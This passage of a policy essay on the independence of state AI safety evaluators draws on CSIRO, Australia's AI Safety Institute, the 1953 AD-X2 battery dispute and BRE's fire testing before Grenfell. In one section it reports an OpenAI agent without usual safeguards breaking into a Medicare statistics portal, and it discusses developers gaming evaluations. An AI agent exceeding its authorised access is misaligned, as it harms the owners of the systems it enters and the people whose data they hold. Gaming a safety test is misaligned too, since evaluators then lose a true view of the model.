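The seL4 case only partly fits the usual complaint about income targets. The team had paying partners, so an agency that only wanted more contract income would have had reason to keep it. Marshall regretted the missing royalties, but neither of his two reasons was that the team earned too little. CSIRO seems to have judged the work by whether it could lead to new Australian companies, and a free, finished product does badly on that test however many people rely on it.

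CSIRO had a better case than its critics acknowledged. A national agency has to leave some fields to enter others, and CSIRO chose AI in 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Turing was slow to respond to language models even after that. The seL4 work also survived outside CSIRO, but partly because UNSW provided emergency money after the closure, which most people would not call "well supported". The research was also unfinished. The team has since extended its security proofs to RISC-V, a newer processor design, with a grant from the Australian Research Council, according to Trustworthy Systems.

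Heiser was defending his life's work, so his description of its quality deserves some skepticism. His point about the contracts is harder to dismiss, because it concerns promises that Data61 made to its partners. The other closures in the same restructuring attracted much less attention and may have been easier to justify.

Like seL4, a good test for a dangerous AI model takes a long time to develop, is most useful when other evaluators can run it, and is unlikely to lead to a company. A government that judged its AI safety body by start-ups or licence fees would be tempted to close the teams that did this work. Even a body with no income target could face that pressure if it belonged to an agency that had to show commercial results.

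### The AI Safety Institute inside the industry department

The National AI Centre, which gives businesses guidance on adopting AI safely, later moved from CSIRO into the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. When ministers announced an AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, they placed it in the same department.

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) gave reasons for having an institute, chiefly that AI was changing quickly and affected every part of government, but no reason for putting it in a department rather than in CSIRO or an arm's-length body. The department's briefs to ministers, which it released with redactions as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), present the location as settled.

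Ministers probably put the institute in a government department rather than in CSIRO because they wanted it close to regulators. Australia leaves AI mostly to the agencies that already oversee medicines, workplaces, online safety and consumer law, and a central team of experts can help all of them. A department can also set up a team without new legislation. But the same department promotes the AI industry, and in their announcement the ministers cited the "significant opportunity" in adopting AI, including the investment it could attract. The institute doesn't have to find commercial uses for its research, as CSIRO does, but its ministers may not welcome bad news about a company they hope will build data centres in Australia.

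The institute is a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, so its head is at least two steps below the minister. It has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The continuing funding matters because NICTA's staff spent two years knowing the month their federal funding would stop. The institute's four teams track emerging risks, test advanced models, advise agencies, and deal with regulators. It has no statutory powers and recruits under ordinary public service rules.

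The institute's findings reach businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre. The department considers this efficient because the centre already has the contacts. But it leaves an organisation whose job is to encourage the use of AI responsible for explaining AI's risks to them. The arrangement would be safer if the institute could also publish its own results without asking the centre, and the ministers' announcement did promise published research.

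In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, described the institute's progress in a speech, *AI Safety Forum*. Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads the institute, and its staff include people who have worked at AISI and Google DeepMind. It signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May. Charlton said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not name the models or report any results. Two research projects were also under way. One, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, concerns the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. CSIRO leads the other, which concerns how people can oversee very capable systems, so CSIRO's turn towards AI has been of some use to the new body.

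Australia's AI Safety Institute also works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according to its *About us* page. These are voluntary, like most such agreements elsewhere. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, doubted that the institute had enough money. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) compared its budget with the figure for AISI in Britain's 2025 spending review, which was about A$460 million, more than 15 times as much. Singapore's institute, in a much smaller country, has about A$11 million a year.

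### The Medicare breach and the plan for a regulator

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after someone asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The Australian institute and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

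The institute was not responsible for responding to cyberattacks, and the agency that received the email caused some of the delay. Still, a developer that took its relationship with a state evaluator seriously would have had a contact there to call. The institute could not require OpenAI to report the breach, and it could not have found out on its own what an unreleased model had done inside the company.

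On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier developer operating in Australia. Companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise a company that refused independent checks of its models. Officials told Information Age that the institute would carry out those checks and stay in the industry department.

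This would give the institute something close to compulsory access without making it a regulator. The separation lets testers talk frankly with a developer's engineers while another body handles penalties. The institute's independence would still be weak if the industry minister controlled its budget and could hold back a report the regulator needed. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the law could still specify who appoints the institute's head and who receives its findings.

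The plan also needs many more testers than a budget of about A$7.5 million a year can pay for. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people would come from and how anyone would know they could do the job.

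## The US National Bureau of Standards and the battery additive dispute of 1953

Under the Australian plan, one body would test AI models and another would penalise developers. The United States divided the work similarly in the 1950s. The National Bureau of Standards tested products for the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against sellers for misleading advertising, and for the Post Office, which could act against them for mail fraud. The Bureau later became NIST, which hosts US CAISI. In 1953 a dispute over one of the products it had tested, a battery additive, led the commerce secretary to force out the Bureau's director, Allen Astin.

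The fullest account is NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history. It supports the Bureau on the science but includes several details that reflect poorly on the Bureau.

### A packet of salts and a slow charge

Battery AD-X2 was a powder added to lead-acid batteries, the kind used in cars. Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer and former bulldozer operator, sold it from Oakland, California. When a lead-acid battery discharges, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on its plates, and charging normally removes them. If the battery is left uncharged for a long time, the crystals grow and harden until the battery barely accepts a charge. Ritchie's company claimed that the powder reduced the harm from this "sulfation" and could restore about 70% of the batteries discarded because of it.

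A slow charge, with repeated cycles of charging and discharging, can revive a sulfated battery without an additive. Ritchie instructed customers to clean the top of the battery and then charge it slowly. A customer who did this might well see a dead battery recover and credit the powder. The only way to find out whether the powder had helped was to treat other batteries the same way without it.

The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. Its chemists identified AD-X2 as a mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, the compounds in Epsom and Glauber's salts, which they already considered useless in batteries.

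### How the Bureau tested AD-X2

The Bureau normally tested commercial products only for other government agencies and avoided naming brands in public. It told anyone who asked that battery additives as a class did not work. Ritchie therefore had a fair complaint in 1948, when the Bureau condemned his additive along with all the others but refused to test it.

George Vinal, the Bureau's battery chief, tested AD-X2 on two batteries in January 1949 without telling anyone outside the Bureau. That June he wrote to the National Better Business Bureau, a business group that campaigned against false advertising, saying that the Bureau of Standards did not test commercial products unless an agency asked. A year later the Bureau of Standards let the group name AD-X2 as ineffective in a bulletin, which went out in 50,000 copies. NIST concludes that the Bureau "did everything in accordance with its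 policy", but in the same chapter it describes letting the group name the product as a breach of that policy.

In January 1951 the Bureau published its evidence in a pamphlet, *Circular 504*. Bureau staff had put additives into five badly sulfated batteries, leaving one cell in each untreated for comparison. Only one of the five contained AD-X2, so the test was weak evidence about Ritchie's product. The circular also reported Army field tests on 200 batteries, which found no benefit either. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last.

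Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators and a congressman contacted the Bureau in the second half of 1951. The Bureau complained that the objections kept changing. The first letters said the Bureau had not tested AD-X2, the next that laboratory tests meant little without field tests, and later ones that laboratory tests mattered but the Bureau's were no good. Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie hired in 1952, added that the batteries had probably been mechanically unsound.

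Astin tried to settle the matter in mid-1952 with a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The Bureau treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. A panel that included Ritchie's people then examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. This test was much stronger than the one in the circular.

Ritchie rejected the result, saying the Bureau had departed from his procedure. The two sides had argued about when to replace some of the acid with water. Astin thought they had reached a compromise a few days before the test began, but nobody had written it down. A signed protocol would have removed this objection, although Ritchie listed nine others.

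### The rival tests at MIT

Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate's small business committee, took up Ritchie's cause and asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to test AD-X2. In December 1952 the committee released a summary of the results with a commentary by Laidler, who wrote that the results showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that the product was valuable and accused the Bureau of grave errors.

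The MIT team had reached no such conclusion. One member, James Beattie, had written that AD-X2 affected batteries but that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. The press release left out his comment. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could reproduce only one of eight reported effects: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only at slow charging rates and in acid much weaker than a working battery normally contains.

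The two laboratories therefore disagreed much less than the newspapers suggested. But it was not until the following June that Harold Weber, who led the MIT tests, publicly told the senators that Laidler's interpretation was not his own. MIT had invited the Bureau to take part, but the Bureau declined because it thought Ritchie's supporters would more readily accept a negative result from MIT alone. This was probably a mistake, since the Bureau's battery experts might have pointed out the problem with the weak acid before the press release.

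The Bureau could also treat critics roughly. After Astin and Laidler argued, one of Astin's deputies sent Laidler's criticisms to the head of Laidler's university department, with a letter about how serious the disagreement was. Treating a critic this way makes it harder to find independent scientists who will check a government laboratory's work.

### How the commerce secretary removed the director

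On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". Sinclair Weeks, commerce secretary in President Eisenhower's month-old administration, was a businessman who had promised to help business, and a company he had helped direct had used AD-X2 and liked it. The postmaster general suspended the order after three days at Weeks's request.

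In March, Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the Bureau, stopped it from giving the public any information about additives. A department official told the Bureau to burn every copy of *Circular 504*. Its staff had the copies locked away instead, and photographed the original data in case somebody destroyed it.

Astin had been trying to meet Weeks, and had proposed in writing that the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government, review the Bureau's work. He received no answer. On 24 March, Sheaffer told him that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

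The law allowed the secretary of commerce to demand Astin's resignation. The director served at the president's pleasure, and an act of 1950 had given the Bureau's functions to the secretary, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. Earlier administrations had treated the post as a professional one, so none had demanded the director's resignation on taking office. That custom did not protect Astin, because the secretary did not follow it, or perhaps did not know of it.

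Weeks made a better point in the same testimony when he said that a small firm could hardly defend itself if the Bureau made a mistake, because it would face the whole power of the government. Ritchie had one formal chance to contest the tests, at a Post Office hearing in October 1952, and chose not to attend. But *Circular 504* had been damaging his sales since 1951 without any hearing.

### What brought Astin back

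On 3 April staff arriving for work found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card "in memory of" Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. As many as 400 employees threatened to resign. The head of the Bureau's weapons divisions warned that his engineers would accept offers from industry and that the guided missile programme would suffer. He wrote this to the acting director, so Weeks may never have seen it.

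Martin (2025), a historian of science, describes how quickly scientific societies organised. Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, heard from a colleague on the morning the news broke, and the society issued a protest eight days later. On 1 May Astin defended the Bureau's values before about 500 physicists, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

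By then the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, had persuaded Weeks to keep Astin on temporarily. Weeks had promised the Senate an inquiry into the Bureau and wanted the Academy to review the battery work, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. In August he reinstated Astin permanently, on the unanimous advice of the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that the law required to review the Bureau every year. Sheaffer resigned in September.

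The Academy's reviewers reported on 30 October that the Bureau's battery testing was "excellent" and that the data were adequate to support its view that AD-X2 was "without merit". They also advised the Bureau to stop testing the product. Astin had already been back in his job for two months, so the finding could not have contributed to his reinstatement. The Academy had helped him earlier by refusing to lend its name to a review on the minister's terms.

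Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory rather than a scientific one, and the later decisions support him. Edward Thye, who chaired the Senate committee, kept asking how so many experienced businessmen could be fools. Ritchie's charging instructions gave the Bureau's scientists a good answer, but Astin would not speculate about customers. The postmaster general cancelled the fraud order in August 1953. A Federal Trade Commission examiner later decided that users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence, and the commission dismissed its complaint in 1956. Ritchie stayed in business, and the Commerce Department apparently never lifted its ban on *Circular 504*.

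The published methods helped outsiders judge the Bureau's work, but they did not stop a minister from locking the pamphlet away. The Bureau's reputation and the threatened resignations made the dismissal politically damaging, and the Academy could bargain because Weeks had no power over its president. These protections worked together, and it is hard to say whether any one would have been enough alone.

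Astin's personality also helped. Martin reports that the Visiting Committee had doubts about him at first and considered using the affair to replace him. But he was mild and avoided politics, and even Thye warmed to him. His predecessor, Edward Condon, an outspoken liberal whom a congressional committee had accused of being a security risk, might have received less sympathy.

### The Kelly committee and the Bureau's military money

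Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the inquiry into the Bureau's mission. Scientific and engineering societies nominated most of its members. According to Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee*, a summary of its report from December 1953, about five-sixths of the Bureau's work was for other agencies, mainly the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. In the 1953 financial year the Bureau received $7.4 million from Congress for its own programmes and $40.1 million from other agencies.

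The military money had damaged the Bureau's main work on measurement. Secrecy rules restricted movement around the site, and weapons projects crowded other laboratories. Junior staff moved to the military side because promotion was faster there. Congress also had less reason to increase core funding for an organisation that looked rich. Congress had paid for a betatron, an electron accelerator, but not for running it, so the Bureau took money from other activities. The Bureau's mission had drifted as it accepted one useful project after another, much as the Turing's did later.

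The committee recommended moving the weapons work to the Defense Department, and four divisions with 2,000 staff moved there in September 1953. The Visiting Committee had advised the same in 1952, so the battery dispute probably hastened the transfer more than caused it. The Bureau's finances took longer to recover. Other agencies still paid for 76.6% of its work in the year after the transfer, and their share did not fall below half until the 1959 financial year, according to NIST. Congress cut the Bureau's core funding to $5.7 million in 1954 before restoring it to $8.4 million by 1957.

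Outside review also became routine. Scientific societies appointed panels that visited the Bureau's divisions every year and reported to the director. The National Research Council, part of the Academy, ran the panels from 1959. The panels gave the Bureau criticism from outside scientists, who would already know its work if another dispute arose.

The committee was less successful on independence. It rejected proposals to move the Bureau out of the Commerce Department. It also wanted the secretary to set non-technical policy on product tests, while the director kept control of the technical side. This would spare the director some political decisions but give them to the office that had removed Astin. The Bureau was eventually able to stop testing commercial products because this was a tiny part of its work, but a state AI safety body could not do the same.

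### How far the case applies to AI models

The biggest difference between testing AD-X2 and testing AI models is access. Anyone could buy AD-X2, so MIT could test it independently and the Bureau could check MIT's results. Ritchie could not stop the Bureau from testing his powder, so he had to attack the results. When access is voluntary, an AI developer can complain to ministers about an unwelcome result, refuse to let a second laboratory repeat the test, and withhold its next model from testing.

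Secrecy is easier to deal with, because outsiders can review in confidence the tests that are too dangerous to publish. Similarly, Kelly committee members with military expertise and consultants of their own choice examined the Bureau's secret weapons projects, and the committee reported publicly that the projects were in very good order. A state AI safety body could have a standing panel with security clearance, appointed by a scientific academy. The body's access agreements with developers would have to let the panel see their confidential material, and panel members should have no financial ties to those developers.

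The Bureau also had to prove that the additive had no benefit, which was hard because Ritchie could always say that a different test would show one. An AI evaluator has the same problem when it finds no dangerous ability, since someone else may later find a way to bring one out. A finding of danger is easier to defend if the evaluator can demonstrate the ability. Even then, a developer could point to millions of users who have come to no harm, as Ritchie pointed to his customers. The evaluator would need to explain why those users' experience does not settle the question, which Astin never managed to do for the senators.

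In an earlier case at the Bureau, a favorable test result stayed in use after later results were worse. In 1942 the Bureau rated two walls coated with a waterproofing paint called Aquella "excellent" after a summer's exposure. By the next year it rated three of its four test walls "good" and one "poor". New York City's building authorities published the first report in full in 1944 and approved the paint, without mentioning the later results. NIST blames the Bureau for not marking the first report as preliminary and for apparently not sending the manufacturer the second. A report on a frontier model should therefore state which version the evaluator tested and when the result should expire.

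## The Building Research Establishment and testing paid for by the tested

The government privatised the Building Research Establishment (BRE), Britain's leading laboratory for fire tests on buildings, in 1997. After that, BRE tested products for paying manufacturers while still advising the government on fire safety. This put it in a weaker position than the National Bureau of Standards, which lost no income by calling Jess Ritchie's battery additive useless because Ritchie had never paid for the tests.

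The results came to light after a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in September 2024. *Volume 1* (2024) covers the government's record and BRE's work for the government, and *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) covers BRE's work for manufacturers.

The fire spread so fast mainly because the tower's outer panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Combustible foam insulation behind the panels also helped it spread. BRE had tested panels of this type in 2001 and the main brand of insulation in 2014.

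### From government laboratory to contractor

The government set up the laboratory in 1921 to research and test building methods and products. Its work on the outside walls of tall buildings grew after April 1991, when a fire climbed the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block in Merseyside. At the time, official guidance judged outer panels mainly by small-scale tests of their surface. A panel with a combustible core could get the best rating, Class 0, as long as its skin kept the flames out during the test.

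In 1994 Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, reported on fires he had lit against ten full-scale wall systems on a nine-metre rig. Flames spread widely over the Class 0 panels in nearly every arrangement, and he concluded that the small tests did not adequately measure the danger. BRE developed his rig into a standard test, which became British Standard 8414 in 2002. Its staff also wrote the pass criteria, one of which was that the temperature at set heights should not stay above 600°C for 30 seconds or more in the first 15 minutes. BRE's witnesses could not explain how they had chosen the criteria, and the inquiry suspected that the figures came from discussion without supporting data.

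For many years BRE was also the only organisation in Britain that could run the test. It drafted changes to the government's fire guidance, and from 1999 one of its employees, Brian Martin, spent half his time on secondment to the ministry responsible for building regulations. So BRE had invented the test, set the pass mark, sold the test to manufacturers and advised on the rules that made them want it.

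Luke Bisby, a fire engineering professor and expert witness at the inquiry, named the privatisation as a clear factor in what went wrong, according to The Construction Index's *Bisby report sets out Grenfell regulatory failings* (2022). The inquiry also thought that BRE's change from adviser to contractor was harmful, because BRE no longer felt a duty to give the government robust and independent advice.

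BRE's contract to investigate real fires shows how the new relationship worked. Its budget stayed at about £100,000 a year from 2006 to 2017, which allowed BRE roughly 15 minutes for each fire. BRE relied mostly on news reports. It summarised a 2010 fire at Sudbury House in London without noticing that the cladding had burned, although a video posted online the same day showed flames climbing the outside. In 2012 officials told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations. BRE repeatedly assured the ministry in its final reports that the regulations were effective, even in a 2005 report on a fire that had led officials to rewrite the guidance.

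### The cladding test of 2001

In December 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass the full-scale test. It warned the government not to wait for a fire that killed many people before acting. The ministry made the full-scale test an alternative to Class 0 instead of a replacement for it, and hired BRE to do more research. An advisory group drawn from the construction industry and building owners helped choose commonly used products to test, and BRE ran 14 full-scale tests in 2001 and 2002.

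One of the walls, which had aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, exceeded the temperature limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were about 20 metres high, twice the height of the rig, and staff ended the test 45 seconds later. The same panel had earned Class 0 in the small tests. Seven of the other ten products in those tests failed to reach Class 0, although their makers advertised them as meeting it.

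Sarah Colwell, who led the project for BRE, told the inquiry that the speed of the fire had shocked her. She and her supervisor, Debbie Smith, thought such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings, but they did not put this in BRE's report of September 2002. The report listed the product as an "aluminium sheet", noted that it met Class 0 but had been one of the worst performers in two other kinds of test, and suggested that the matter might need further consideration. BRE's witnesses said that their job had been to present the data, and that the ministry had to decide what to do about it.

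The official who received the report, Anthony Burd, knew the test fire had been fierce and fast. But the ministry did not publish the results, warn the industry or find out how many buildings had the panels, and Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the Grenfell fire. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry thought officials had shelved the results and then forgotten them, and found no evidence that they had deliberately ignored a danger they understood. Smith and Martin did not mention the test even in June 2017, at a meeting to advise the government on Grenfell Tower's cladding.

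Manufacturers had little to do with this failure. Neither BRE nor the ministry told the seven firms that their products had missed Class 0. The engineering company WS Atkins had warned BRE in a survey that flames generally spread rapidly over aluminium panels with combustible cores, but the inquiry found no sign that the ministry had followed this up. The ministry was paying for the work, so manufacturers' fees cannot explain BRE's muted report. A tester can also fail a public client if it thinks its duty ends when it hands over the data.

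### The Kingspan test of 2005

Kingspan makes K15, a combustible foam insulation. Under guidance in force from 2007, builders could use combustible insulation on a building more than 18 metres high only if the complete wall system had passed the full-scale test. A pass did not cover the same insulation in a different wall.

BRE tested a wall containing K15 foam on 31 May 2005. The foam sat behind non-combustible cement-based boards that nobody would have fitted to a real building. Kingspan chose the boards to represent every kind of non-combustible panel. Two Kingspan managers said that BRE staff had helped choose the components and had suggested that a pass could lead to a report supporting K15 behind any such panel. Colwell denied giving this advice. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not find her evidence convincing and thought it likely that BRE had encouraged Kingspan to hope for such a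 report.

The wall passed, but BRE refused to write the wider report. A Kingspan employee later told his managers that BRE was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested". Kingspan still told customers that K15 was suitable for tall buildings. In a 2006 leaflet, it claimed that the test had given K15 a certificate. Kingspan withdrew the leaflet after BRE complained, but went on presenting the result as a pass for the product, apparently without further complaint from BRE.

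Kingspan also changed the foam in 2006 but kept citing the test of the old version. In December 2007 a wall with the new foam failed a fire test badly. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after they put out the source of the fire, but in the written report they recorded only that the system as a whole had failed, as Kingspan wanted.

The ministry took no part in these tests. It gave manufacturers a new way to get combustible insulation onto tall buildings and then did not monitor how they used it. Kingspan noticed that few customers understood the test, and customers sometimes accepted the company's word without seeing the report.

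### The Celotex tests of 2014

Celotex, a rival manufacturer, wanted a share of the market that Kingspan had created. In November 2013 its staff estimated a wall's chances of passing the fire test with different outer panels: less than 50% with aluminium composite panels, 80% with panels that hardly burn, and 90% with cement-based boards like Kingspan's. One employee, Jonathan Roper, warned that "trying to do the right thing" would mean re-educating the whole market.

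On 14 February 2014 BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top of the rig. Philip Clark, who managed BRE's test hall, wore a camera that recorded him telling the Celotex team he had "seen worse". The inquiry found that he also discussed ways to improve the design, although he denied doing so.

The wall passed the second test, on 2 May, for which Celotex used thicker outer panels. Celotex also put boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, over an important row of temperature sensors and at the top of the rig. Thinner panels in a different colour covered the boards.

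BRE left the boards out of its written description of the wall. Celotex noticed the omission and did not correct it. Celotex also asked BRE to remove a photograph in which the boards were visible, and gave a false reason. BRE kept the photograph, but two of its staff checked the report without noticing that the photograph did not match the description. Celotex then sold the insulation, RS5000, as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height", and presented it to Grenfell Tower's cladding contractor as safe for the building.

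Clark said he had not known about the boards, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry did not believe him. He had signed for outer panels of two thicknesses, and during the test his camera recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". The man who built the rig said nobody had tried to hide anything from BRE. BRE's delivery note for the boards was missing, and the inquiry doubted that this was a coincidence. But it found no evidence that Clark had anything to gain personally, so bribery does not explain his conduct.

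The ministry was not involved in the Celotex tests either, but it had reason to worry about how firms were using such results. Officials knew by 2013 at the latest that many people in the industry misunderstood the guidance, but they did not clarify it before the fire. By February 2016 they also knew of concerns that builders were routinely putting combustible insulation and polyethylene-core panels on tall buildings.

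### How the laboratory came to serve its clients

The inquiry concluded that BRE had sacrificed rigour and independence "in favour of financial sustainability". Over the years its staff had come to see their job as helping clients solve problems. Nobody had trained Clark in what independence required, and no manager had discussed with him the limits on how much advice he should give.

Poor records made favours easy to hide. BRE asked for drawings of each wall, but its test-hall staff had no training in reading them, and the drawings sometimes arrived after the test. Clark drafted the report on Celotex's second test using the drawings for the first. A complete list of deliveries and a check of the half-built wall would have revealed the extra boards, or at least prevented anyone from claiming ignorance.

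The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which assesses laboratories and certifiers, was meant to check the testers. The inquiry found that the service trusted them too much and did not investigate failings properly. Its only sanction was to suspend or withdraw accreditation, which was voluntary.

Fee dependence normally leads to capture because clients can switch to a more lenient tester, but for much of this period Kingspan and Celotex had no other British laboratory to use. They could still have decided not to test at all, and each new attempt brought BRE another fee. BRE also cared about its standing in the industry. The inquiry thought that when an industry group invited Smith to a meeting about combustible insulation in July 2014, she was more alarmed by the threat to BRE's position as an adviser than by the risk to the public. BRE's monopoly therefore did not make it independent,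 and the residents of tall buildings, who most needed an honest result, were not its clients.

Privatisation only partly explains BRE's failures. The inquiry found that BRE's work on external walls was poor from 1991, six years before the sale. BRE's report on the Knowsley Heights fire did not mention that the panels were combustible, probably because its investigators thought Class 0 meant that they were not. The ministry's press office had also asked officials to play down the fire. BRE was already making serious errors under public ownership, and the sale gave its staff more clients to please without improving their methods.

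### BRE's defence and the blame placed elsewhere

BRE said that the client alone decided what to build on the rig in the manufacturers' tests, and it printed a statement to this effect in every report. This is a fair description of how the test worked, but the inquiry answered that BRE could still have checked that the wall it burned matched its description. BRE defended its 2001 report by saying that BRE had only presented data. That defence is weaker, because BRE knew or should have known that the ministry had no fire scientists of its own.

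The Grenfell Tower Inquiry blamed many others besides BRE. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the firms that made the cladding and insulation. Arconic, which made the tower's outer panels, had known since 2005 that they burned dangerously when fixed the way the builders later fixed them, and concealed this. The British Board of Agrément, a commercial body that certifies building products, let Kingspan supply wording for the certificate for its K15 insulation. The Board advised in that certificate that anyone planning to use K15 above 18 metres should consult Kingspan.

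The inquiry also severely criticised the government for ignoring the 1999 committee's warning and, after 2010, letting its drive to cut regulation delay even matters of life and death. Michael Gove, then housing secretary, admitted in 2023 that the guidance had been "so faulty and ambiguous" that unscrupulous people could exploit it, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Final report into Grenfell disaster gives damning verdict*. Clear guidance would have left Kingspan and Celotex less to gain from a pass, but BRE would still have had a duty to describe the walls accurately.

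### Whether a regulator should do the testing

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator, which would also judge whether products met the required standards and issue certificates. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* calls this state certification and suggests that BRE might once have been equipped to provide it.

On 26 February 2025, the government accepted 49 of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle, according to Gowling WLG's *Government publishes response to Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2 Report*. It agreed to create the regulator, which would oversee construction products and building control, as well as license contractors for higher-risk buildings, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. But the regulator would not test or certify products. The Construction Index's *Rayner rejects Grenfell Inquiry's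 certification recommendation* reports that it would police the existing commercial system instead.

There is a reasonable case for keeping testing separate from regulation. A regulator that has certified a product has a motive to defend its certificate if the product later proves dangerous. A separate regulator can also punish a careless tester. Running test halls would also take money and attention from enforcement.

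The weakness of the government's answer is that manufacturers can still choose and pay their testers, so the testers have the same reason to please them. The regulator will have to detect favours that neither side wants to reveal. It could do this if it had its own fire scientists, made unannounced visits, and received every full test report, including those for failed tests, directly from the laboratory. It would go further if the regulator also chose the laboratory and collected the fee on the laboratory's behalf.

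Combining the jobs would have removed the manufacturers' hold over the tester, but it would not have guaranteed action. In 2001 the ministry paid for the tests, received the results and wrote the guidance, but did nothing about the panels. Under either arrangement, somebody has to have a duty to act on a bad result. Australia's plan to separate AI testers from a regulator would depend on the same duty.

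### What carries over to AI evaluation

State AI safety bodies are mostly publicly funded, so they do not depend on fees as BRE did. A private evaluator hired by AI developers does depend on fees, and so would a state body with a target for outside income. If a government wants developers to pay for testing, a levy on all of them would be safer than a fee for each test, because the evaluator's income would not depend on whether a particular developer liked its last result.

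The choice of test matters even when no fee is involved. Celotex could estimate its chances of passing from the type of panel it put on the rig. An AI developer could also submit a version of its model with extra safeguards for testing, or allow too little time for the hardest tests. Evaluators therefore need to choose the tests themselves and check that the model on sale is the one they examined, though developers' control over access makes both harder.

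BRE's help to clients has a less exact parallel in AI testing. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards should normally tell the developer, because the purpose is to make the model safer. Clark's advice would be equivalent to telling the developer which questions the model had failed, so that the developer could train the model to answer those without fixing the underlying weakness. Holding back some questions for a second test, run by different staff, would reduce this danger.

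Whoever controls a test result controls what others learn from it. Kingspan was reluctant to show customers its test report, and the ministry left the 2001 results unpublished. An AI evaluator's agreements with developers should let it publicly correct false claims about its tests and take serious findings to ministers without being asked. BRE's staff did not think it was their job to approach ministers in this way.

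Other features of the BRE case apply poorly to AI testing. The fire test had a fixed pass mark, and passing gave manufacturers access to a valuable market, so they had a strong reason to rig it. Evaluators such as AISI do not declare models safe, so developers have less to gain from cheating on any one test. The lack of a verdict also makes it easier for a developer to describe an inconclusive result as reassuring.

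A burned wall leaves physical evidence. Celotex's second rig stood for 17 days after the test, and years later the inquiry could work out what had happened from photographs, delivery notes and Clark's camera. An AI evaluator can keep a better record, because a computer can log every question, answer and setting. But when a model runs on the developer's machines, some of those logs may belong to the developer, and the evaluator will need a right to copies.

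## Government laboratories run by universities and contractors

When the British government privatised BRE, it gave up the laboratory altogether. A government can instead keep a laboratory, or at least continue to fund it, and hire an outside body to run it and employ its scientists. The United States has done this since 1943 at Los Alamos, its first nuclear weapons laboratory. Britain did it at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) from 1995 to the end of 2014.

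Having a university or contractor run the laboratory is attractive for a state AI safety body mainly because the scientists are not civil servants, so civil service pay limits do not apply to them. The main drawback is that ministers and legislators have to control the laboratory through a contract.

### The rules for American research centres

The American version is the federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). A university, nonprofit organisation or company runs each centre for a federal agency, its sponsor. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, Gallo (2026) counts 41 centres with 12 sponsors. They did more than $31 billion of federally funded research and development in the 2024 financial year, about 17% of the federal total.

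The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, sets the rules for these centres. The government is rewriting it, and the Defense Department has used the new text on research since February 2026, according to the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul*. The new text, in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the policy on these centres from the older version, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*.

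A centre can see government data and suppliers' confidential data that an ordinary contractor could not. It must therefore be free of organisational conflicts of interest, work in the public interest with "objectivity and independence", and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Its agreement must also bar it from competing with private firms for federal contracts. Without that ban, firms would have good reason to withhold their designs from a possible rival. The ban does not cover the rest of the organisation that runs the centre, so a university can run one and still bid for other federal work.

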